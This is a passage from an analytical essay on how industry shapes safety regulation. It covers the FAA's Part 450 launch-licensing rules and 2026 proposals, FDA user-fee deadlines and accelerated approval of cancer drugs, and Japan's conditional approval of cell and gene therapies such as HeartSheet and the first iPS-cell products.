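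Launch companies mainly asked for freedom in how to prove safety. The first of seven principles in the FAA Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *ARC Recommendations Final Report* (2018) was that the rules should measure whether an applicant could meet the casualty limits, while "means of compliance may vary and should be left to the operator". The companies accepted the existing limits and tried to make it cheaper and faster to show that they met them, which fits the interests of businesses that need a licence.

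Lockheed Martin refused to endorse the answers. It supported streamlining but objected to removing safety requirements, or turning them into guidance, without specifying what would replace them. It gave crew rest as an example of a requirement that should stay. Boeing also withheld full endorsement because it had not had time to review everything. Lockheed Martin had decades of experience and may have had a commercial reason to defend rules it already knew how to meet, but its objection was fair, because nobody can compare a requirement with a replacement that hasn't been written.

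The FAA published its proposal in 2019 and said it advanced the committee's proposals, but companies disagreed. Blue Origin wanted the agency to delete every prescriptive part, and the Commercial Spaceflight Federation, a trade association, complained that the agency had ignored regulatory text drafted by the committee. The agency answered that the text had never had broad support within the committee. It also refused requests to reconvene the committee, though it met separately with five companies and industry groups to hear their questions.

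The final rule of 2020 gave companies much of the flexibility they had asked for:

- The agency moved detailed requirements for software and flight safety analysis into guidance, where they became one acceptable way to comply.
- It dropped a default under which a launch would legally have begun when the rocket or its major parts arrived at the launch site. It would settle the starting point with each company instead.
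- It allowed alternatives to the 0.001 threshold for large accidents, if the company could show that they were equally safe.

It did not allow alternatives to the main casualty limits, and it kept requirements on work shifts and rest, which Lockheed Martin had defended.

Part 450 also set a separate, looser limit for people working for other companies at the launch site, whom it calls neighbouring operations personnel. The rule allows them ten times the individual risk it allows other members of the public. The FAA acknowledged that this and some other provisions might increase risk, but judged the increase minimal and worth the benefit. But the rule also began to count people on ships, whom the old limit had left out.

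### Five years of paperwork

Part 450 took effect in March 2021. In March 2026 the new committee, which the FAA had convened to suggest improvements, sharply criticised how the rule was working. Its members said that the agency bundled its comments into large batches, kept asking for more documents and spent months or years in discussions before the official 180-day clock started. Only one company had successfully moved an old licence to the new system. A company proposing a new method of proof felt "guilty until proven innocent", because reviewers treated the FAA's guidance as if it were binding.

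Some of this followed from what the industry had requested. In 2018 the companies wanted review to start as soon as an application was "complete enough". The FAA Aerospace Rulemaking Committee of 2026 listed that phrase as a barrier because reviewers interpreted it differently. Flexible rules create a similar problem. When applicants may choose any method, someone must first decide whether the method is sound, which takes more time and expertise than checking that they followed one named in the rule.

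According to the committee, FAA leaders acknowledge that the workload has grown faster than the staff, which would slow any careful review. The delays therefore don't show that Part 450 is too strict. The committee also reported industry's view that the extra documents brought no "commensurate safety benefit". Testing that claim would require counting the faults that reviewers found and asking whether the companies would have found them anyway.

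In 2018 the industry committee wanted a company's own process for finding and controlling hazards to be the core of the rules. By 2026 the new committee wanted the casualty calculation to be the core test for a licence, and complained that hazard analyses had no defined numerical threshold. This is surprising given the theory that companies like procedural rules for their predictable cost, but the cost is predictable only if the regulator and the company agree on when a hazard analysis is complete.

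But the committee wanted to replace the numerical threshold for large accidents, 0.001, with a qualitative requirement that such events be "extremely remote". It also asked for an immediate blanket waiver for vehicles returning from orbit. It had a good technical argument. A returning capsule can't usefully abort, it may have to cross populated land to reach its landing site, and the calculation doesn't account for how unlikely it is to fail. However, operators currently have to seek waivers one by one, which gives the FAA an opportunity to examine each vehicle and route. A blanket waiver would remove that opportunity. The main casualty limit would remain, but that limit alone would permit a vehicle with a tiny chance of injuring nine people.

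The committee also asked the FAA to consider raising the main limits. It argued that they were old, that they might make launches from inland sites impossible, and that methods of analysis had improved. It objected that Part 450 had added people on ships to the calculation without raising the total allowed. Suppose a launch poses a risk of 0.8 in 10,000 to people on land and 0.3 in 10,000 to people at sea. It would have passed the old rule but would fail the new one, because the total is now 1.1. People at sea faced the same risk under the old rule, which didn't count it. Raising the limit to account for them would also let a company expose people on land to the extra risk.

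Like a limit per flight hour for drones, a limit per launch lets the total risk grow with traffic. If every launch were exactly at the limit, the public could expect one casualty every 50 years at 200 launches a year, and one every five years at 2,000. The FAA suggested to the committee that the whole industry share an annual risk budget instead. Some members were interested, but the committee did not agree on any approach.

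### The proposals of 2026

President Trump had already signed Executive Order 14335 on 13 August 2025, directing the Secretary of Transportation to "reevaluate, amend, or rescind" Part 450 as appropriate. The order aimed for many more launches by 2030. The FAA proposed changes in July, October and November 2026, none of which would raise the limit of 1 in 10,000.

| Proposal | Casualty limit | Proof required | Environmental review |
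|---|---|---|---|
| July: waive 13 mostly environmental laws | Unchanged | Unchanged | Largely removed |
| October: five rules on applications and safety analyses | Unchanged | Reduced | Unchanged |
| November: new option for uncontrolled re-entries | Unchanged | An analysis of how the vehicle breaks up may replace a casualty calculation | Unchanged |
| November: flight abort by phase | Unchanged | The company may justify switching off the abort system for one phase | Unchanged |
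| November: one casualty figure for flights that go off course | Unchanged | One average replaces a calculation that companies had read in different ways | Unchanged |

The July proposal would remove the most protection. It would waive the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study a project's effects before approving it, along with laws on clean air, clean water, noise and endangered species. *Cleared for Launch* (Inman, Stimers and Perry, 2026), an analysis for the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that the Secretary may waive such laws after consulting other agencies on whether the laws are necessary to protect public health, safety, property and national interests. The FAA planned to hold those consultations during the rulemaking.

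The proposal goes well beyond the 2026 committee's advice to narrow the reviews and exempt more launches from them. The White House order therefore explains the proposal's scope better than that advice does. People who live near a launch site would keep their protection against falling debris but could lose much of their legal protection against noise and pollution.

The October proposals would change the application process by letting companies apply electronically, combining three safety analyses into one submission, dropping duplicate analyses, and giving companies more room to argue that an alternative is equally safe. In *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Five Actions to Accelerate Commercial Space Licensing*, the US Department of Transportation says the proposals would keep the FAA's safety standards. Electronic filing clearly would, but the effect of giving companies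 more room to argue for alternatives depends on how closely FAA staff examine each argument.

In November the FAA turned to the rules on large accidents, and *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (Jspace News, 2026) describes its proposals. The first covers vehicles that fall out of orbit naturally, with nobody controlling where they land. Instead of calculating expected casualties after a failure, their operators could show that the vehicle would break up too thoroughly for a single event to injure several people. This is much narrower than the blanket waiver the committee wanted, because it excludes controlled capsules. The FAA's reasoning is sound if the break-up predictions are accurate, because the fragments would scatter over a huge and mostly empty area. The danger is that a dense part could unexpectedly survive.

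The second proposal would let an operator turn off the abort system during one phase of flight and turn it on again later. The operator would still have to show that an abort in that phase would not materially reduce the risk. Turning the system off would add a new way for it to fail, since it might not come back on.

The third proposal could change which launches pass, although it is described as a clarification. Suppose a rocket goes off course. The expected casualties are 0.002 if the abort system works and 0.03 if it doesn't, and the limit is 0.01. A company that calculated the two outcomes separately would fail on the second. The new wording would average them by probability, so if the system works nine times in ten, the result is 0.0048 and the launch passes. But some companies had been counting only one of the two outcomes. For a company that had left out the worse one, the new wording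 would be stricter.

The expected savings are small. The FAA estimates, according to Jspace News, that the re-entry option would save each applicant $5,777, or about 60 hours of an engineer's time, and that the single average would save each operator $1,347. Changes of that size can't account for the years of delay that companies complained about. The comment period on the three November proposals was due to close on 9 December 2026. The US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space* also announced a hiring drive at the FAA's space office and a major overhaul of the rules in 2027. The overhaul will be companies' next chance to seek a higher casualty limit, and the extra staff may shorten the wait more than any of the proposals.

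### Why bystanders have a limit and passengers do not

Governments' liability for damage abroad may explain part of the contrast. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a country must compensate other countries for damage that its launches cause on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. This gives the US government a reason to limit the danger to bystanders abroad. But the treaty does not cover a country's own citizens, so it does not explain why the casualty limit protects people in Florida as much as people in the Bahamas.

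According to PolicyRisk, US law requires a launch company to insure itself against claims from bystanders up to an amount set by the FAA, typically $100 million to $500 million, and the federal government covers claims above that amount. Passengers sign away their claims, so their deaths would cost the government much less. Liability therefore predicts that bystanders get the stricter rule. It explains the one-in-a-million limit on each individual's risk less well, because that limit hardly affects the total bill.

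Consent is another explanation, and a fairer reason to treat the two groups differently, because passengers choose the risk and bystanders don't. The looser limit for workers at the launch site fits this explanation, since they accept some danger by taking the job. But those workers are still covered by a numerical limit, and the FAA certifies airliners even though airline passengers also choose to fly. Consent can justify a higher risk limit for space passengers, but it can't justify having no limit.

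Passengers' consent also depends on the quality of the information they receive. The industry has not set up a voluntary system for reporting safety problems, partly because companies fear that reports would scare investors or help competitors. COMSTAC wanted the safety records shown to passengers to cover only American vehicles and to leave out mishaps that the FAA judged irrelevant to people on board. It also wanted the FAA to count NASA's approval of a spacecraft as government certification when companies inform their passengers. Leaving out irrelevant mishaps may be sensible, but a company that wants government certification while limiting what goes into the safety record is not behaving as the theory of buyers' trust predicts.

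The industry attributes the lack of passenger safety rules to the small number of flights, and SpaceNews reports that Congress first extended the ban on such rules because there was too little experience to base them on. It would take about 810 flights without a fatal accident to show, with 95% confidence, that a vehicle was safer than NASA's 1 in 270 standard, and all American companies together had flown only 51 missions by May 2025. But NASA set its standard without waiting for 810 flights and judges designs by calculation, which is also how the FAA protects the public from rockets that have never flown. Scarce data is therefore a better reason to expect an imprecise passenger rule than to have no rule.

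The FAA's conflicting duties can't explain the contrast either, because they apply equally to bystanders and passengers. The law requires the agency both to promote and to regulate commercial spaceflight, a dual role similar to the one Congress removed in aviation in 1996 after a major accident. Even with that dual role, the agency wanted to begin work on passenger rules in 2023.

Companies' need for permission helps explain which safety rules they seek. A launch company can't fly until it satisfies the FAA about public safety, so it urgently needs a workable launch rule. Once licensed, it can sell seats after completing the consent procedure. A passenger safety rule would give it no new permission and might restrict what it can already do. So the industry pressed for a faster launch rule and told Congress that passenger rules could wait for decades.

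The strict limit on risk to the public came from government launch ranges, not from this motive, and the companies accepted it because they had to. Their need for a licence affected how they prove safety much more than the level of safety required. When the 2026 committee addressed that level, it wanted the FAA to consider allowing more risk.

The theory that companies accept strict rules to win customers' trust explains space launch less well. It predicts strong protection for buyers and weak protection for third parties, but the industry has the reverse. This may be because of who the customers are. Most private passengers so far have been wealthy people looking for adventure, who may see the danger as part of the experience. NASA is more cautious, but it has the expertise and bargaining power to demand a safety standard in its contracts. Companies may need a federal standard to fill seats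 if they start selling to ordinary travellers, who cannot inspect a spacecraft or negotiate over its design.

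## Medicines: statistical studies of faster approval

American law protects patients much more strongly than space travellers, although neither can inspect the product they rely on. A company must prove that a new drug is safe and that it works before selling it. Drug companies did not write that requirement, but since 1992 they have negotiated how quickly the FDA applies it, and patients have helped change what counts as proof. Researchers have followed hundreds of the resulting approvals for years, which is not yet possible for drones or passenger rockets.

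### Where the strict requirement came from

A company usually tests a new drug on animals and then in three phases of human trials. The first phase checks safety in a few dozen people, the second looks for a suitable dose and signs of an effect, and the third compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The company runs and pays for these trials. The FDA's doctors and statisticians analyse the data themselves but do not repeat the trials. The agency then approves the drug or sends a "complete response letter" listing what is wrong. The rule is rigorous because a useless drug should fail in the third phase and people outside the company check the result.

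Congress built this system in response to disasters. The 1938 law, passed after the sulfanilamide deaths, covered only safety. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the safety evidence was inadequate and delayed the application by repeatedly asking for more. By late 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected thousands of children.

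Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over prices, and his bill was struggling. In July 1962 the press reported Kelsey's story, and within three months Congress had passed a law requiring proof that drugs work. Thalidomide was an odd argument for that requirement, because the problem with the drug was that it was dangerous. Better support came later, when the FDA reviewed the drugs it had let onto the market before 1962. By 1984 it had reached decisions on most of 3,443 products and found that 1,051 of them, all sold lawfully, were ineffective.

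### Paying for faster review

By the 1980s, critics of the FDA complained more about how long it took to approve drugs than about the drugs it refused, according to *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012). Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies would pay the FDA to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency would aim to decide on most applications by a deadline. Congress has to renew the fees every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate a "commitment letter" that sets the deadlines and other goals.

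The deadlines are now six months for priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement in treatment, and ten months for most others. For drugs with a new active ingredient, the review period starts two months after the application arrives. Companies bargained over the FDA's speed, and the letter doesn't change the evidence a drug needs for approval.

FDA reviews took more than 29 months on average in 1992, and the median approval time is now 12 months for standard applications and 8 for priority ones, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). The Chamber, a business federation, adds that 70% of new medicines used to be approved abroad first, while about 70% are now approved first in the United States. It credits the fee programme for the change. But the programme brought money and deadlines together, so these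 figures can't show how much of the improvement extra reviewers alone would have produced.

### Drugs approved just before the deadline

Deadlines might also lead to worse decisions. A missed deadline is obvious immediately and may count against the FDA when Congress renews the fees, while a mistaken approval may not be discovered for years. Officials therefore have a reason to finish on time even when another month of work would be useful.

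In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) studied 313 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2004, comparing the 97 approved in the last two months before a review deadline with the others. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports a rate of 14% for the drugs approved near the deadline and 3% for the rest.

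The FDA disputed the result, saying its own records gave different approval dates. Janet Woodcock, its head of drug evaluation, called the deadlines "guidelines" and said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready. Another official had authorised managers to miss a deadline if necessary.

Carpenter admitted to some errors, including four or five missing black box warnings, but said that some were also missing from the FDA's records. After the correction, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline had severe problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. That is about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. At the second group's rate, the first would have had about four, so the excess is about nine drugs. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that wide,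 but the correction reduced the ratio of the two rates from more than four to about three.

Reviewers may also finish easy applications early and leave difficult ones until the last weeks before the deadline. Drugs approved in those weeks would then have more problems even if nobody had rushed. But the comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, which were presumably among the hardest cases. If difficulty were the whole explanation, those drugs should have had many problems too, although the combined figure doesn't show their rate separately.

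The 2012 study covered a longer period and addressed this more directly. Carpenter and three new co-authors compared drugs approved just before a deadline with those approved earlier and later, and compared the timing of decisions with that in the years before deadlines existed. They also matched similar drugs with one another. They found that approvals were concentrated just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved then had higher rates of market withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. They associated such safety problems with tens of thousands of additional hospitalisations, adverse reactions and deaths.

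Carpenter and colleagues saw evidence in the records of the FDA's advisory committees that the damage occurs late in the review, when officials decide what the label should say and how to manage known risks. If so, many of these drugs still deserved approval but needed better warnings from the start. The remedy could then be a few more weeks of work on the label, which would harm patients much less than a refusal.

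Neither study shows that the deadlines did more harm than good. Carpenter and his co-authors acknowledge that the benefits of faster decisions could outweigh the extra safety problems. In 2008 Carpenter suggested that Congress rely less on deadlines and pay for many more reviewers, which might deliver much of the speed without the last-minute rush.

### The agreement due to start in October 2027

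The current fee law expires on 30 September 2027. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, describes the fee agreements as negotiated between the FDA and the regulated industry, with Congress deciding the final language. The FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, the current agreement, instead describes its contents as the product of discussions with industry "and public stakeholders".

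The meeting records for the next agreement fit the law firm's description better. The FDA's *PDUFA VIII* page lists 57 meetings with industry between early November 2025 and early January 2026, and three with patient groups, consumer groups and other outsiders. FDA (2026) minutes show that in April 2026 some of those outsiders objected that the deal emphasised speed and contained no measures of public health, such as whether the fees were producing safer drugs. The agency replied that the changes refined existing practice and would not compromise safety standards. In May the FDA (2026) told the groups that negotiations had closed.

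The public hearing in September followed the same pattern, with officials and industry representatives presenting most parts of the deal together before 22 outside speakers shared 75 minutes, according to the agenda in FDA's *Public Meeting on the Recommendations for Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* (2026). The imbalance resembles the one Wagner and colleagues found when they counted early contacts on air pollution rules, but Congress has provided for the PDUFA negotiations and the FDA publishes minutes.

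The draft is less one-sided than the meetings. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) explains that the FDA could extend a deadline once, by three months, if an inspection finds problems at a factory and the company responds. That would relieve some of the pressure that Carpenter and colleagues studied, though only for manufacturing faults. An outside body would also examine how the FDA conducts first reviews, with the stated aim of reducing avoidable refusals, missed deadlines and extensions, but it would not have to examine whether drugs approved near a deadline cause more harm.

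Some of the changes would favour American companies. An applicant would pay half the usual fee if its evidence included an early trial in the United States, and only companies based there could claim the small-business waiver. The FDA's meeting list labels both as the agency's own proposals, although they look like attempts by companies to raise rivals' costs. The Chamber also wants the fees to pay for rebuilding the FDA's review staff after the cuts of the past year. Industry support for this part of the deal fits the theory of buyers' trust, or at least a wish for faster service, since companies that need permission have good reason to want a regulator with enough staff to give it.

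The public comment period closed on 16 October 2026, and the FDA must send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*. RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup* reported that a senior FDA official said after the November midterm elections that the results were unlikely to affect user fee renewal.

### AIDS activists and surrogate endpoints

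The second bargain, accelerated approval, concerned the evidence required for approval as well as speed. In the late 1980s an AIDS diagnosis usually meant death within a few years, and patients who needed a drug could die before a trial measuring survival was finished. In October 1988 more than a thousand activists, many from the group ACT UP, surrounded the FDA's headquarters and demanded earlier access to experimental drugs. They also studied trial design and proposed specific changes.

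One answer was to use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that researchers expect to predict a benefit to patients. For AIDS drugs it was the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. The FDA approved didanosine in 1991 partly on the basis of CD4 counts, and in December 1992 it issued general rules for accelerated approval. A company could now sell a drug for a serious condition if a surrogate endpoint was "reasonably likely" to predict benefit. The company then had to run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA could withdraw the drug if the trial failed. This is a form of conditional approval, which lets a company sell a product on early evidence but requires it to supply better evidence later.

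The activists had powerful allies in the drug companies, which stood to gain from earlier sales, and in a White House council on competitiveness, led by Vice President Dan Quayle, that was also pressing for faster approvals. But patients had their own reasons for wanting faster approval, which complicates the theory that buyers want strict review because they can't judge a drug for themselves. People with a fatal illness and no treatment may reasonably prefer an uncertain drug to a long wait for a proven one.

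Early access had left patients with more drugs to choose from but little information about which ones to take, and some activists later wanted more proof. In 1993 the European Concorde trial reported that people with HIV but no symptoms who started the AIDS drug AZT early had higher CD4 counts than those who waited, but did not live longer over about three years. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which had grown out of ACT UP, urged the FDA to require a large trial of a new drug, saquinavir, before granting accelerated approval. Other activists objected, and the FDA approved the drug in 1995.

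### What later trials found about cancer drugs

Cancer drugs accounted for more than 80% of accelerated approvals between 2010 and 2020, according to *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025). The usual surrogates are tumour shrinkage and progression-free survival, the time before the cancer grows or the patient dies. Neither reliably predicts how long patients live. A drug may delay tumour growth by three months without extending patients' lives, because the cancer then grows faster or the drug does harm.

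In 2008, for example, the FDA granted accelerated approval to Avastin, a drug for several cancers, to treat advanced breast cancer after a trial in which it delayed the disease's progression by about five and a half months. Later trials found a much shorter delay and no improvement in survival, while the side effects included bleeding and heart failure. The FDA withdrew the breast cancer approval in 2011, over the manufacturer's objections. If the FDA had required evidence of longer survival in 2008, it would not have approved Avastin for breast cancer.

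Researchers have measured how often this happens by tracking each approved use separately, since one drug may treat several cancers. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, examined 46 uses that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2017, so that each had more than five years of follow-up. Naci and colleagues examined 90 uses approved between 2012 and 2020 and checked their status in November 2024.

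| Outcome | Liu and colleagues (46 uses) | Naci and colleagues (90 uses) |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 63% | 57% |
| Withdrawn | 22% | 18% |
| Still waiting for confirmation | 15% | 26% |
| Shown to benefit patients | 43% (longer or better life) | 30% (longer life only) |

The two studies' results differ less than the last row suggests. Liu and colleagues counted improvements in quality of life as well as survival, and the drugs they studied had had more time to produce results. For 33 of the 90 uses in the later study, nobody yet knew whether patients lived longer. Of the other 57, 27 (47%) had a survival benefit.

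Regular approval is also weaker evidence of benefit than it sounds. Of the 51 uses in the study by Naci and colleagues that the FDA converted to regular approval, 25 had evidence that patients lived longer and 26 were converted on surrogate endpoints, so the confirmatory trial often confirmed another surrogate result. Relying on surrogates can be reasonable when a disease progresses slowly or when patients in the comparison group later switch to the new drug, because either makes a survival difference hard to detect. But a company can then meet its obligation without anyone learning whether the drug extends life.

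In Liu and colleagues' study, the seven uses still awaiting confirmation had been on the market for a median of 6.3 years. The time from FDA approval to withdrawal had fallen from 9.9 years to 3.6, but the time to regular approval had risen from 1.6 years to 3.6.

Once a company can sell a drug, it has less reason to hurry its trials, because a late trial no longer delays its income and an unfavorable result may end it. The breast cancer figures in Naci and colleagues' study are consistent with this. Uses with a survival benefit took an average of 16.3 months to reach conversion or withdrawal, and those without one took 36.4 months. But there were only six such uses, and a trial of a very effective drug tends to reach a clear result sooner, so the difference doesn't prove that companies delayed unfavorable results.

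### The 2022 reform

The FDA could withdraw drugs that failed their confirmatory trials, but the process could take years. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011. A confirmatory trial showed in 2019 that it did not work, but its maker contested the withdrawal, and the FDA did not remove it from the market until April 2023.

In December 2022 Congress tried to fix both the late trials and the slow withdrawals. The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act lets the FDA require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval. The company must report on the trial's progress about every six months, and the FDA can take action against a company that doesn't pursue its trial diligently. The act also gives the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing approval.

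Some evidence suggests that the first change should help. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (2025) reports that companies finished confirmatory trials sooner when they had started them before accelerated approval. Part of the difference may arise because companies that start early are better organised, and a legal requirement would not make every company equally well organised. But starting early also makes it easier to recruit patients, who are often reluctant to join a trial in which they might not receive the drug once any doctor can prescribe it.

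Under the Act, the FDA "may" require the confirmatory trial to start early, so the effect depends on how often the agency does so. The Act also doesn't require the trial to measure survival or quality of life, so a company could start on time, report every six months and still finish with another surrogate result. Most of the approvals in the studies above came before the reform, so those studies can't show whether it has worked.

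### The harm of early approval and the harm of delay

A regulator's caution can also lead to deaths when it delays a good drug. Nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if the FDA had approved the drug sooner, whereas doctors can identify at least some of the people injured by a bad drug it approved. Counting only safety problems and withdrawals therefore makes fast approval look worse than it is.

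Naci and colleagues tried to measure both sides for Medicare, the federal insurance programme that covers Americans aged 65 and over. They estimated how many patients had used each drug between its accelerated approval and the FDA's decision to convert that approval to a regular one or withdraw it, with a cut-off at the end of 2020. They used the trial results to estimate how much longer those patients had lived than they would have on the existing treatment.

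About 179,000 patients received early access and had gained an estimated 76,000 years of life by the end of 2022, an average of about five months each. That is a large gain for people with advanced cancer, but three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced 68% of the total. Of the 90 uses, 41 produced no gain and four appeared to shorten lives. About 30,000 patients took drugs for uses that were later withdrawn.

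Early access also cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. American analysts often treat $100,000 to $150,000 as the most that a year of life in good health should cost. Nearly 60% of the extra money went to uses with no survival benefit. Medicare could have spent that money on other treatments, so paying for even the harmless drugs in this group meant giving up health gains elsewhere.

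On these estimates, accelerated approval added more life than it took away among the patients who used it, but the FDA could have kept most of the gain while approving fewer drugs, if it had been able to recognise the best ones from early evidence. It might sometimes be able to, because drugs with a larger benefit in their first trials also reached regular approval faster, according to the 2025 study of confirmatory trials. With a higher threshold, the FDA would still reject some drugs that later proved valuable.

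The estimate of 76,000 years may also be too high because it assumes that, without accelerated approval, patients would have waited until the date the drug actually received regular approval. A company that couldn't sell its drug in the meantime would probably have finished its trial sooner. Naci and colleagues tested this by capping early access at 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial. The cost per year of life fell to about $179,000, which suggests that the later months of early access were poor value. But without early sales, some small companies might have run out of money, and their drugs might never have reached anyone.

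The study leaves out younger patients and doesn't measure pain, side effects or quality of life. It also applies trial results to Medicare patients, who are often older and frailer than the people in trials. Some patients may value the chance of a large benefit more than the average suggests, if their doctors explain how uncertain it is.

### What outcomes cannot show about authorship

None of these studies compares a rule companies helped to write with one they did not. Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs approved at different times, mostly under deadlines the industry had negotiated. The cancer studies followed only drugs that had received accelerated approval. Both kinds of study can show that a rule let through drugs that later caused harm or failed to help, but not that the rule would have been stricter without the industry's involvement.

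Industry's part in the fee agreements is well documented, so the agreements come close to meeting two of Carpenter's conditions for capture, intention and action. The third condition, harm to the public, is harder to establish because the nine or so additional drugs with severe safety problems have to be weighed against the benefit of faster review for every other drug. With accelerated approval, the harm is better measured, but industry's influence is harder to isolate. Activists, FDA officials, companies and the White House all wanted faster access, and the surviving drugs can't be used to determine whose demand was decisive.

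The studies also leave out drugs that the FDA refused and drugs that companies abandoned because they expected a refusal. Those drugs are part of the evidence of how strict a rule is. If the industry had weakened the standard of proof over time, one sign would be that drugs similar to past failures were now being approved. A study of approved drugs alone would not detect this.

Researchers could better test the rule's content by comparing otherwise similar cancer drugs approved before and after the 2022 reform, to see whether confirmatory trials finish sooner and failed drugs leave the market faster. To learn who wrote the provisions behind any difference, they would also need the drafts Congress considered and a record of the changes companies requested.

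## Cell and gene therapies: approval routes compared across countries

Comparing countries can sometimes show what would have happened under a different rule, which studies of approved drugs can't do. Regulators apply different rules to similar products, and occasionally to the same one. Cell therapies put living cells into a patient, and gene therapies add or change genetic material. Both are hard to test in the usual three phases of trials, because the cells may come from the patient's own body, a fair comparison may need sham surgery, and some diseases affect very few people. Japan and the United States have both made special arrangements for these products. The arrangements differ in what a company must prove before selling and in what happens if the proof never arrives.

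### Japan's time-limited approvals

Japan's system took effect in November 2014. Two years earlier, Shinya Yamanaka of Kyoto University had shared a Nobel Prize for turning adult cells into induced pluripotent stem (iPS) cells, which can develop into almost any tissue. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's government wanted to build an industry on such discoveries. Scientists and an association of companies, the Forum for Innovative Regenerative Medicine (FIRM), pressed for quicker approval. The health ministry drafted the law, so companies had less control over the text than companies had over the American drone committee's draft. But the ministry was writing for a government that wanted these products on sale.

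In Japan, conditional approval of a cell or gene therapy requires confirmation of safety and a reasonable prediction that the product works, according to *Japan's R&D and Application Practices* (2026) from AMED, the government's medical research agency. The approval lasts up to seven years and can be extended. During that time, the company can sell the product, usually with public insurance paying, while it collects data on every patient. It must then apply again and show that the product works, or the approval ends.

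The first product to receive conditional approval in Japan was HeartSheet, Terumo's treatment for severe heart failure (Pharma Japan, *Japan Grants 1st Conditional Approval to Terumo's HeartSheet*, 2015). Surgeons removed muscle from the patient's thigh, a factory grew cells from it, and the surgeons then laid five sheets of those cells on the heart. The main evidence in 2015 was an uncontrolled trial of seven patients.

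Terumo had five years to compare HeartSheet patients with similar people who had not received it. The health ministry (MHLW) extended the period to eight years because contracts with hospitals took longer than expected. MHLW's *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2024) gives the outcome for 49 treated patients and 102 controls. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the treated patients died of heart disease at 1.9 times the rate of the controls. The true ratio could plausibly be between 0.8 and 4.4, so the study found no sign that HeartSheet lengthened lives, though it doesn't prove that the treatment shortened them.

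The unadjusted figures looked better for Terumo, because 20% of the treated patients died compared with 28% of the controls. But the controls were about ten years older on average. Terumo also argued that treated patients felt better. After a year, an estimated 26% of them had severe symptoms, compared with 65% of the controls. The reviewers answered that the doctors who rated those symptoms knew who had received the treatment. When a central laboratory measured how well the hearts pumped, the treated patients had improved no more than the controls.

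A ministry committee refused full approval on 19 July 2024, and the company said the next day that it would stop selling HeartSheet, according to Pharma Japan's *Terumo to End Sale of HeartSheet after Panel’s Thumbs-Down* (2024). The rule for removing a product from the market was therefore rigorous, but HeartSheet had entered under a lenient rule and stayed on sale for almost nine years. Another nine patients in the study had muscle removed but never received the treatment, because the cells grown from their muscle did not meet the product's specifications.

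Collategene is better evidence of how much the conditional route lowered the standard for entry, because its maker, the Japanese company AnGes, had already tried the ordinary route. The product is an injection of DNA meant to make new blood vessels grow in a diseased leg. According to MHLW's *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2019), AnGes applied in 2008 and withdrew the application after the regulator could not definitively conclude whether the drug was safe and effective. A later international trial stopped recruiting because too few patients joined.

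AnGes applied again in 2018 with largely the same main studies and one new Japanese study, and the committee backed a five-year conditional approval. The approval covered only the healing of ulcers in patients who were poor candidates for surgery to restore blood flow, not the pain that AnGes had also wanted to treat. Even for this narrower use, the reviewers concluded only that the product was "expected to have a certain level of efficacy", which would not normally be enough for approval.

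AnGes sought full approval in 2023 but withdrew the application in June 2024. The conditional approval expired and distribution ended, according to The Pharma Letter's *Collategene sales rights deal terminated in Japan and the USA* (2024). Citeline's *AnGes To Withdraw, Refile HGF Gene Therapy In Japan* reported that the company planned to apply again.

By the end of August 2024, two of Japan's first four conditionally approved products had left the market. The other two, a treatment for spinal injuries and a virus that attacks brain tumours, had not yet received full approval. Four products are too few to give a useful failure rate. If each had the same chance of failing, that chance could plausibly be anything from 7% to 93%.

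### The first iPS products

The ministry has kept using the system. On 6 March 2026 it conditionally approved the world's first two products made from iPS cells, according to Jiji Press's *Japan OKs World's 1st iPS Cell-Based Products* (2026). ReHeart, from the start-up Cuorips, is a patch of heart muscle cells. Amchepry, from Sumitomo Pharma, is made up of nerve cells that surgeons transplant into the brains of people with Parkinson's disease.

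The studies behind the iPS cell therapies followed only seven or eight patients each for one to two years, without randomised controls. The surgeon Hiroshi Kawaguchi objected to this in a comment quoted by Progress Educational Trust's *World's first approval of iPS cell therapies for commercial use*. Calling such data "confirmation of safety" is generous, because even if none of eight patients suffers a particular serious harm, the true risk could still be as high as 31%.

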